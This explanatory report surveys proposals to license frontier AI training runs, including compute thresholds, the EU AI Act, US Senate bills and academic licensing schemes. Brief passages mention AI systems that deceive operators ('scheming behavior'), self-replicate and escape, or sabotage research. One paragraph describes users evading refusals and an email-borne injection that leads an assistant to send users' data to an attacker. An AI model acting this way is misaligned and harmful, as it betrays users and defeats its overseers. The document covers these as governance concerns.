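# Proposals to license frontier AI training runs before they begin

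## What it means to license a training run

A training license is government permission that a developer must hold before it starts to train an AI model. The proposals cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments already require permission before a company sells a new drug or flies passengers, but inspectors can examine the drug or the aircraft. An applicant for a training license has only a plan, a computing budget and an expectation of what the finished model will be like.

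Since 2023, US senators, academics and advocacy groups have drafted proposals to license training runs, though some call the license a permit or an authorization. Lawyers also use the term "approval regulation". *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of litigation risks, applies it to licensing and certification schemes that clear a product in advance. As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a licensing requirement for training. California, New York and the European Union impose duties to plan, report or notify, but a developer who meets them can begin a run without waiting for approval.

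### From raw data to release

Developers build a frontier model in overlapping stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, lists data preparation as the first stage. Staff collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then filter and clean it. Pre-training comes next. The model starts as a large network of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Software feeds it billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. A language model's task is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

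Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge that few people would want as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct, as in mathematics and code. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training used to take roughly 1 percent of the training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put the share at 10 to 20 percent and expect it to grow.

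During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. Runs often fail, and engineers restart them from the last good checkpoint. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so the developer or a regulator can test it before the run ends, and a thief can copy it.

After training, the developer combines the model with other software and puts it to use, often starting with its own staff. It later releases the model to outsiders, either through a service that keeps the weights on the developer's computers or as open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

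### Four places to require permission

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Smith (2024) identified three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. He used the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license to make its data centers available for training frontier models. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of those data centers and, once the model was finished, for another license to offer it to customers.

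Each license could carry its own conditions. Smith wanted secure facilities and hardware, controls on who can access the model, programs against insider threats, and regular tests of the model's capabilities during training. Before deployment, the developer would have to show that the model behaves safely and fix any problems the tests had found. After deployment, it would have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behavior. Smith conceded that the science of evaluation was at an early stage and that leading developers still found new capabilities in models they had already deployed.

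A government could also license possession of a model's weights, which Smith treated as a matter for security conditions. The weights outlast the run, and anyone with enough hardware can use them. A rule on possession would therefore cover a company that bought or downloaded a frontier model without training one, and it would still apply to a developer that kept its model off the market.

A legislature does not need to create a separate license for every stage. Smith described a single license, granted before development begins, whose conditions apply through deployment. He also described a license for deployment alone, which the licensor (the public body that grants or refuses it) would give only to developers who had trained the model safely. That design gives developers a reason to train safely, but the licensor can refuse the license only after the model exists.

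Smith found no obvious choice of US government agency to license training runs. The Commerce Department was taking charge of reports on large models, the Energy Department had its national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets, and many people wanted a new agency. Whichever agency issued the licenses, he thought its speed might matter most.

### Licenses and weaker duties

If the government has not answered, a developer that needs a license must wait to begin training, while one that only has to notify the government can go ahead.

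The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of notification. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses that threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, so the Commission can be notified before the model exists. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has extra duties, but the run can continue. A US executive order of 2023 worked in a similar way at 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim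 and Koessler, 2024) describes the order as requiring developers to tell the government about current and planned work on such models, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. The order has since been rescinded.

Registration puts a firm or a run on an official list. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised) would require companies operating in the United States to register every run above 10^25 FLOP in a government database. If a registry can turn applicants away, registration is in effect licensing. Smith described licensing as registration with a body that then requires certain practices.

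In an audit, a regulator or a third party checks a developer against a standard. Even a compulsory audit may not stop a developer from going ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, must evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a licensing system, a short-staffed regulator would instead delay developers, who would have to wait while it worked through the queue.

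Liability applies last, when a court makes the developer pay for harm that has already occurred. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that California's SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 FLOP, required safety plans and let the attorney general seek damages from developers who failed to take reasonable care. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would not have required anyone to get permission to train. Smith objected to relying on liability on the grounds that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to deal with afterwards. An advantage of liability is that no official has to judge a model in advance.

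A country could also move from one of these duties to another. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield describes a path in which companies would first notify regulators of planned frontier runs. As risks rise, regulators would ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. They might eventually require approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield argues that this would add little burden, because companies already plan and assess such expensive runs with care. That argument is stronger for sharing an assessment than for seeking approval, because much of the burden of approval is the wait.

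### Licensing the firm or the run

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes in a footnote that a license can apply to an activity or to whoever carries it out. A run license covers a single plan, which specifies the model, the amount of computation and the precautions. A firm license is more like a bank's and covers every run the company undertakes while it holds the license.

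Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating firms, though they take no position on whether the rules should include licenses. They think AI developers resemble banks, whose products can turn dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on the product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it ships. Some of the risks they list for AI are not tied to a particular model. For example, a foreign power might steal a secret algorithm and build its own system with it, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced general-purpose AI, which would exclude startups.

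A licensing body makes fewer decisions if it approves companies instead of individual runs, but then no one outside the company has to review the plan for a very large or unusual run before it starts. A law could require both a general license for the company and a short application for each run above a certain size.

### Why permission at release may come too late

Several harms can happen before a model reaches the public. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model during training from a data center with poor security. Weights can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. That leak followed a limited release, but an employee with access could also leak the weights of an unreleased model.

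The company's own use of the model is the harder case because it is ordinary business. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and recent cases fit this prediction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. At that time the company did not plan to offer it for general sale, so a license for public release might never have applied to it.

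Insiders may work with versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters, and the models may have access to code, training systems and security controls. Delaney and colleagues worry about employees who misuse a model or copy its weights, and about models that interfere with the research they assist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that rules often regulate "deployment" but exempt "research", so a company can use a powerful system for daily work without triggering any obligation.

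These harms are reasons to control a model before release, but only some of them are reasons to require a license before training. Theft and leaks make a good case for an early license with security conditions, because a licensor can inspect a data center and its access controls before a run without predicting anything about the model. The benefit is limited, though, since Delaney and colleagues think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one. For harms from internal use, it would be enough to license the finished model's use inside the company, and the licensor could then test the model itself. The remaining danger arises during the run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that traits such as a tendency to deceive, if they appear at all, would probably appear during training, which they say is when a model's capabilities are hardest to establish. A licensor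 who wants to refuse a run on those grounds has to rely on a forecast.

### Measuring a run in advance

Most proposals need a way to pick out the runs that matter, and many use a compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For a standard language model the European Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

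FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on making its prediction and about four on working out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The example run falls between a threshold of 10^25 operations and one of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Under the guidelines, developers can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip are a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, of which half is achieved. At that rate, 16,000 chips would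 need about 53 days for the example run.

Regulators still have to decide which computation to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning and some of the computation used to produce artificial training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. If post-training made up a fifth of the total, the example run would come to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would not change the result here, but it could for a run closer to the threshold.

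Computation is loosely linked to capability through scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error or performance to the resources used to train it. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend using thresholds as a first filter to choose which models deserve a closer look.

Only some of the leading proposals use such a number. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the training plan and later certify the finished model. The advocacy group ControlAI proposes three tiers of license, starting with one for training. The table's thresholds for Andrea Miotti's plan *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements.

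| Date | Author or title | Trigger | Where permission attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Models that could be dangerous; 10^26 FLOP suggested as a first test | Release, possibly also training |
| September 2023 | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Advanced general-purpose models; no compute figure | The company developing the model |
| 2023, later revised | Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27 | Training |
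| August 2024 | *Certified Safe* | Projects at the frontier | Training, then release |
| 2024 | Miotti, *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27 | Training |
| July 2025 | Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* | Planned frontier runs | Training, after a period of notification only |
| Undated | ControlAI | Compute thresholds | Training and release |

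## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Senate bills that followed

The US Senate began hearing proposals to license AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, called for a licensing regime in March at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* hearing (2023). The idea drew much more attention on May 16, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Judiciary subcommittee that his own industry should be licensed. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired that subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. By September the two had made licensing the first item in a legislative framework. Senators introduced two related bills in 2024 and 2025, but neither would require developers to get permission to train a model.

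### What the witnesses asked for

In his opening statement at the May hearing, Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above some level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023, a rush record). When Senator John Kennedy later pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Each model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and outside experts would then audit the results. Under this proposal, a company would need a license for the effort, but the tests would apply only once a model existed.

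Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define what it regulated. Altman answered that the easiest way was to set a threshold for the amount of computation, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred to base the definition on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Computation is more workable for a training license, since a model's capabilities can only be guessed at before it is trained. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses only for the much more powerful systems that might follow the models of 2023.

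Altman came closest to proposing a training license when Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause. According to the transcript, Altman preferred audits and "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". An untrained model cannot pass a test, so he may have meant standards for the plan or tests of the previous model, or he may have misspoken. His answer also runs into Hawley's question in the transcript, so the wording is weak evidence of what he wanted. He went on to accept that a company might one day find a reason not to train its next model, though OpenAI had not found one. OpenAI later changed its position on licensing.

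Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, proposed a review before release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs, for any system a company planned to offer to something like 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he told Hawley that deployment should wait until developers had good safety cases. He thought research should continue.

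IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. When asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools, she agreed that some potentially should.

Several senators were keener on licensing than she was. Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch both compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without a license. Altman called it "a great analogy". It implies that developers would need a license before training a model. But a nuclear regulator can study a reactor's design to work out how it should behave, and no witness explained what an AI regulator would study instead.

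Hawley argued that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and said he would rather let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, recommended a "testing and auditing regime" but did not ask for a license. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with priority given to biological, cyber and radiological misuse. Testers would examine the model at regular checkpoints during the run so that the developer could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. Congress could make the tests compulsory and require a pass before deployment.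 He suggested that NIST, the government's institute for measurement and standards, oversee the tests. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

Testing at checkpoints avoids having to judge a model before it exists, but Amodei did not say who could stop a run if the model failed a test partway through. He also acknowledged that the science of testing was in its infancy and that it was hard to learn all of a model's bad behaviors without releasing it widely.

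Amodei described AI progress as predictable from the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He extrapolated from this progress and concluded that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack within two or three years. This forecast about the whole field can justify having a policy, but a regulator would need a prediction about the specific model to refuse a license for its training run.

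### The framework, clause by clause

Blumenthal opened the July hearing with a list of standards that he thought both parties could support. The first was a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high risk AI development" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). He and Hawley published their framework in early September; Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, dates the announcement to September 8. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text. The framework has five headings, each with one paragraph, and licensing comes first.

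The licensing paragraph covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A facial recognition model can be small and cheap to train, so a compute threshold would not cover it, and its risk comes from how it is used. A developer who trains a general image model may not know whether a police force will later use it to identify faces. Requiring permission before training would therefore be awkward for the second kind of company unless the developer had to declare a purpose first.

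Companies in both groups would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management
- pre-deployment testing
- data governance, meaning control over the data it collects and uses
- reporting of adverse incidents

The framework names these programs without describing them. A company would maintain all four continuously, so the license looks more like a bank's than like a permit for one training run. Nothing in the paragraph would require a licensed company to seek further approval before it starts training a larger model. Pre-deployment testing is the only condition tied to a specific event, the model's release.

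The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses and would work with other enforcers. The senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between the regulator and the companies it oversees. This partly addresses Hawley's complaint in May, although the rules themselves were still to be written. His preferred remedy, allowing harmed people to sue AI companies directly, has its own heading. The other headings cover export controls, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

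The framework omits much of what a licensing law needs. It gives GPT-4 as an example but sets no threshold, and GPT-4 is a poor long-term marker because ordinary models have since overtaken it. The framework also sets no standard for refusing a license. A company with all four programs in good order might be entitled to one, or the licensing body might be free to turn it down because its next model looked dangerous. The framework also doesn't specify whether a company must hold the license before it starts training. "Companies developing" such models would have to register, which could mean before the run, during it, or after it but before the product goes on sale.

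Supporters filled in the missing details in different ways. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) described a regime to determine who could *develop* such models. The article also quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who testified for licensing on September 12 and compared it to a driver's license. He described a requirement that would apply before a model or application is made available. The advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute backed licensing in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), but they asked for tiers, which the senators' text does not include, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

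### What had to be settled first

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) was the fullest response from an advocacy group. The center, which later drafted its own licensing bill, praised five parts of the framework: licenses for advanced general-purpose models, required safety practices, government monitoring of the field, liability, and controls on the spread of advanced AI. It read the licensing paragraph as requiring companies to obtain a license when developing advanced general-purpose models.

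The center then said that a bill would have to add specific criteria for which systems were high-risk and give the oversight body the power to revise them. A fixed count of operations would not be enough, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The center pointed to "effective compute", a measure that Anthropic was using to adjust for this. It also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting.

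The center suggested that the licensing body assess a developer's technical safeguards, its information security and its model's dangerous capabilities, including whether the model could write malware, design biological weapons, replicate itself or deceive people strategically. Nobody can test for those capabilities until training has produced at least a checkpoint, so the center's list suits a deployment license, or a license that the body reviews during training, better than one granted before training begins.

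The center observed that leading companies struggled to predict when new skills would emerge, and concluded that oversight could not be optional. Unpredictability is a good reason to watch a run closely, but it makes licensing the run beforehand hard to justify, because the licensor would be guessing along with the applicant.

The center raised a similar problem when it discussed liability. It wanted developers to pay for any harm above $100 million, even without proof of negligence, arguing that any detailed standard of care for AI could be obsolete within a few years. License conditions are also detailed standards, and they would become outdated just as fast unless the oversight body kept rewriting them.

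The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University was sympathetic, but argued that before the government could license AI companies, someone had to define safety, responsibility and the harms those companies should prevent. It offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms from AI systems, as a starting point. The catalog would help with harms that have already happened, but little with the training runs that most worried licensing's supporters, because those runs would produce models with abilities no earlier model had.

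Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. He still listed licensing as part of the framework a year after its release, at a September 2024 hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). The next relevant bill came from other senators.

### S. 5616: a veto over release

Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill followed a letter that a group of senators wrote that April. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with an authorized budget of $50 million. The office would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

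The bill defines a covered model as one that is trained with more than 10^26 operations, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either general-purpose or designed for work in one of the dangerous fields. A company becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the sponsors clearly had the period before training in mind. But the two definitions fit together badly, because a model that nobody has trained has used no operations and has no users. A developer could therefore argue that none of its duties had begun.

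Section 8 sets out the duties. Owners of very large data centers would report the location and owner of each one. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would check the identity of foreign customers. Developers would follow government standards for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and for "other appropriate techniques" to reduce the listed risks during development and training. They would also protect their model weights under cybersecurity standards and report their compliance with all these requirements to the office.

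These duties cover the training run, including how developers select and process their data, but none of them requires developers to get approval. The Secretary of Commerce could set timelines for the section's requirements, and might use that power to require a developer's report before a run began. That would be notification rather than licensing, because the office would have no authority to refuse permission after receiving the report.

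The data-center rule would not have caught every large run either. It applies to sites with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed the European Commission uses. A company with 25,000 of them, running at half that speed, could reach 10^26 operations in about 94 days:

10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 8.1 million seconds

Alstott, a RAND witness, had asked the Senate in September 2023 for a lower threshold, for example by requiring owners to report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips.

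The bill's strongest controls apply at deployment. A developer would test its finished model with an evaluation designed by the office, submit the results and give written notice. The office could then review the model, and would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. Officials would compare the model with a baseline of what a person could do to create such a threat without it. If they found that the developer had not reduced the risk enough, the head of the office could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days allowed for each. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

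This comes close to a deployment license, but a developer could release a model if the office took no action. The office "may" review a model but does not have to. The bill bans the deployment of models that the office has prohibited, and contains no express ban on releasing one during a review. In the bill, "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a covered model internally without any review.

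S. 5616 includes a standard for refusal, which the 2023 framework lacks. Such a standard was possible because officials would have test results to consider. They would still have had to decide how much mitigation was enough, using scoring rubrics that the bill leaves the office to write.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

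### S. 2938: compulsory testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on September 29, 2025, with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program, within 90 days of enactment, for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold could easily fall behind the technology.

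Each covered developer would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over material that could include its code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the system. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these obligations. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, the same amount that S. 5616 had set as a maximum.

As in the earlier bill, a developer is covered once it takes steps to start a training run. On a broad reading, S. 2938 would let the department ask for details of a planned run and fine a company that withheld them. The department could not stop the run, however, or block a release because of what its testers found. The program would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend containment measures, but a developer that had cooperated fully could deploy the system even if the report found serious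 risks. For companies willing to cooperate, S. 2938 is therefore weaker than S. 5616 at the point of release.

This bill's testing would be much broader than the 2024 bill's, which covered only weapons and cyberattacks. It would include loss of control, "scheming behavior" in which a system deceives its operators, and significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labor markets. The bill defines loss of control so loosely that it covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", which every chatbot does at times. The loose definition matters less in a program that only gathers evidence than it would in a standard for refusing a license.

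The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". It would have to update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The two senators had put licensing first in 2023, but now they wanted test data before anyone designed a license. That order is reasonable, and it partly answers CSET's demand for definitions.

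Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, was more pessimistic. It agreed that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but said that compulsory disclosure backed by such fines made it a regulatory scheme in practice, which was certain to grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new money. Without funding, the program could do little of the testing that its later recommendations depend on.

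The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and that was still the latest action on the bill in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* (2025). It too will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a later bill that would restrict development itself.

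## Academic proposals to license development

Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing first in their framework without explaining why a government should step in before a model exists. Anderljung and 23 colleagues from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tried to explain this in a paper two months earlier, in July 2023. The paper described three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate, and considered licensing as one response. Scholars in Britain and China have proposed more specific licensing systems, while a group based at Stanford University doubts that licensing would reduce the risks much.

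### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues begin by claiming that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but its skill at a particular task may improve less evenly. Researchers had seen language models get better quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. More abilities can appear after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model can do more once someone fine-tunes it or connects it to a search engine. Developers also cannot test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform.

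Critics had argued that some of these jumps come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for exactly correct answers, a model whose answers have been getting steadily closer will appear to improve suddenly when it starts getting them right. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact success is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car avoids a crash. They add that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure will predict the result. This is enough to defend their premise, which only requires that a competent developer can be taken by surprise.

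The second problem is controlling a model once people are using it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private data to the attacker. Developers often cannot tell a good use from a bad one, because a model that writes advertising copy can write propaganda in the same way. Safeguards are hardest to design for abilities the developer has not yet discovered.

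The third is that models spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Besides the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, the paper gives several examples of imitation. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it. A Stanford team spent less than $600 on Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though the paper notes that later research found that models copied this way fall short of the original.

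A training license's security conditions might prevent a model from being stolen or leaked, but they would not stop a competitor from building a similar one unless the competitor also needed a license. A cheap imitation like Alpaca would fall below any licensing threshold designed for frontier runs.

### A license for the riskiest work

Anderljung and colleagues conclude from these problems that regulators should be involved during development, at release and afterwards. They want experts, companies and civil society to write safety standards, and they want developers to report more to regulators. They compare three ways to make developers follow the standards. Voluntary certification would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could fine developers, but only after they had broken the rules. Of the three, only licensing can stop a developer beforehand.

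"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes reserving licensing for activities where evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker methods look inadequate. It argues that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, since no deployed model seemed to have the severe abilities the paper describes. The paper was published well before the release of models with strong cyberattack abilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

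If licensing became justified, they would start by requiring a license to deploy a model widely, similar to the approval of a new drug. They argue that this might not be enough, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. A deployment license also would not cover a company that never releases its model but sells intellectual property created with it. Overseeing development would also give regulators earlier information, which they could use to update the rules.

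The paper cites two American precedents for requiring approval during development. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights and must fly under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Both show that a government can regulate research as well as products. But the aircraft already exists when it needs a certificate, and the program covers pathogens and toxins whose dangers are known. Both are therefore closer precedents for licensing possession of a trained model than for licensing a training run before it starts.

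The suggested conditions for a development license are modest: adequate security against theft, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper also proposes that the government subsidize smaller organizations so that the requirements do not shut them out. Only the risk assessment depends on a prediction about the model, and the paper concedes in an appendix that no rigorous method exists for predicting whether a planned model will be broadly capable and dangerous.

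The paper's safety standards include some ways to work around this. Developers could first train small versions of a model and use them to predict the full version's behavior. They could test more often during the full training run, or begin it only after meeting agreed safety milestones. They could also avoid large jumps by limiting each new run to some multiple of the computation used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an adjustment for better algorithms. Such a limit would be easy to write into a license, but it relies on modest increases in scale bringing only modest increases in danger, and the paper's first premise is that this sometimes fails.

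As evidence of support, the paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 94 percent of whom somewhat or strongly agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training. An expert could agree with this and still oppose making the assessment compulsory, let alone giving a government the power to reject it. The public polls in the paper are more relevant to licensing. In a January 2022 poll, 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April survey found 70 percent support.

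In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, such as ones that could escape human control. They also wrote that governments should be ready to halt development if worrying abilities appear. Like the 2023 paper, the paper calls on governments to prepare for licensing rather than to license every large model immediately.

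### From notification to approval

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes more of the steps between notifying a regulator and needing its approval. In his paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024 and released in July 2025, regulators would eventually require a safety case containing evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of the company's security, and a testing plan. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or accredited auditors could carry out the assessment themselves.

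In the final stage, the approval of particular runs, Belfield would have regulators refuse any run unless they can be assured that its risks are low enough, so unclear evidence would lead to refusal. As long as capability forecasts are poor, a regulator who applied this standard literally might have to refuse every run that went well beyond earlier ones, while one who accepted a company's best guess would refuse almost none. The paper does not specify how much assurance would be enough.

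It is more specific about enforcement. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies make them, so governments could let a developer accumulate chips only if it accepts oversight. Data centers would report how their chips are used. Under one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for a secret run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chips are computing. Regulators would halt a run that breaks the rules, and could penalize both the developer and the data center.

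Belfield expects the licensor to make only 5 to 20 decisions a year, because regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each of which does a frontier run only once or twice a year. He writes that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. Such a run would be hard to hide because it would use tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity. He acknowledges that the case for his plan would be much weaker if more computation stopped producing better models, algorithms improved a great deal, or developers learned to spread a run across many sites.

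### A permit system drafted in China

In August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences included licensing in a full draft law, which has no official status. The English translation is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under the draft, a national AI office would take the lead in drawing up a "negative list" of products and services. Anyone who wanted to research, develop or provide something on the list would need a permit first. Everything else would only require filing information with the authorities.

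The permit requirement therefore depends on an official list instead of an amount of computation. The office would compile the list by considering how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole it. The draft puts nothing on the list. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of expert comments, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the list contained. Another contributor, Mingli Shi, warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. The draft sets separate duties for foundation models, the broad category that includes frontier models. One is a yearly report from a mostly external oversight body. Whether training a foundation model would also require a permit depends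 on what the office puts on the list.

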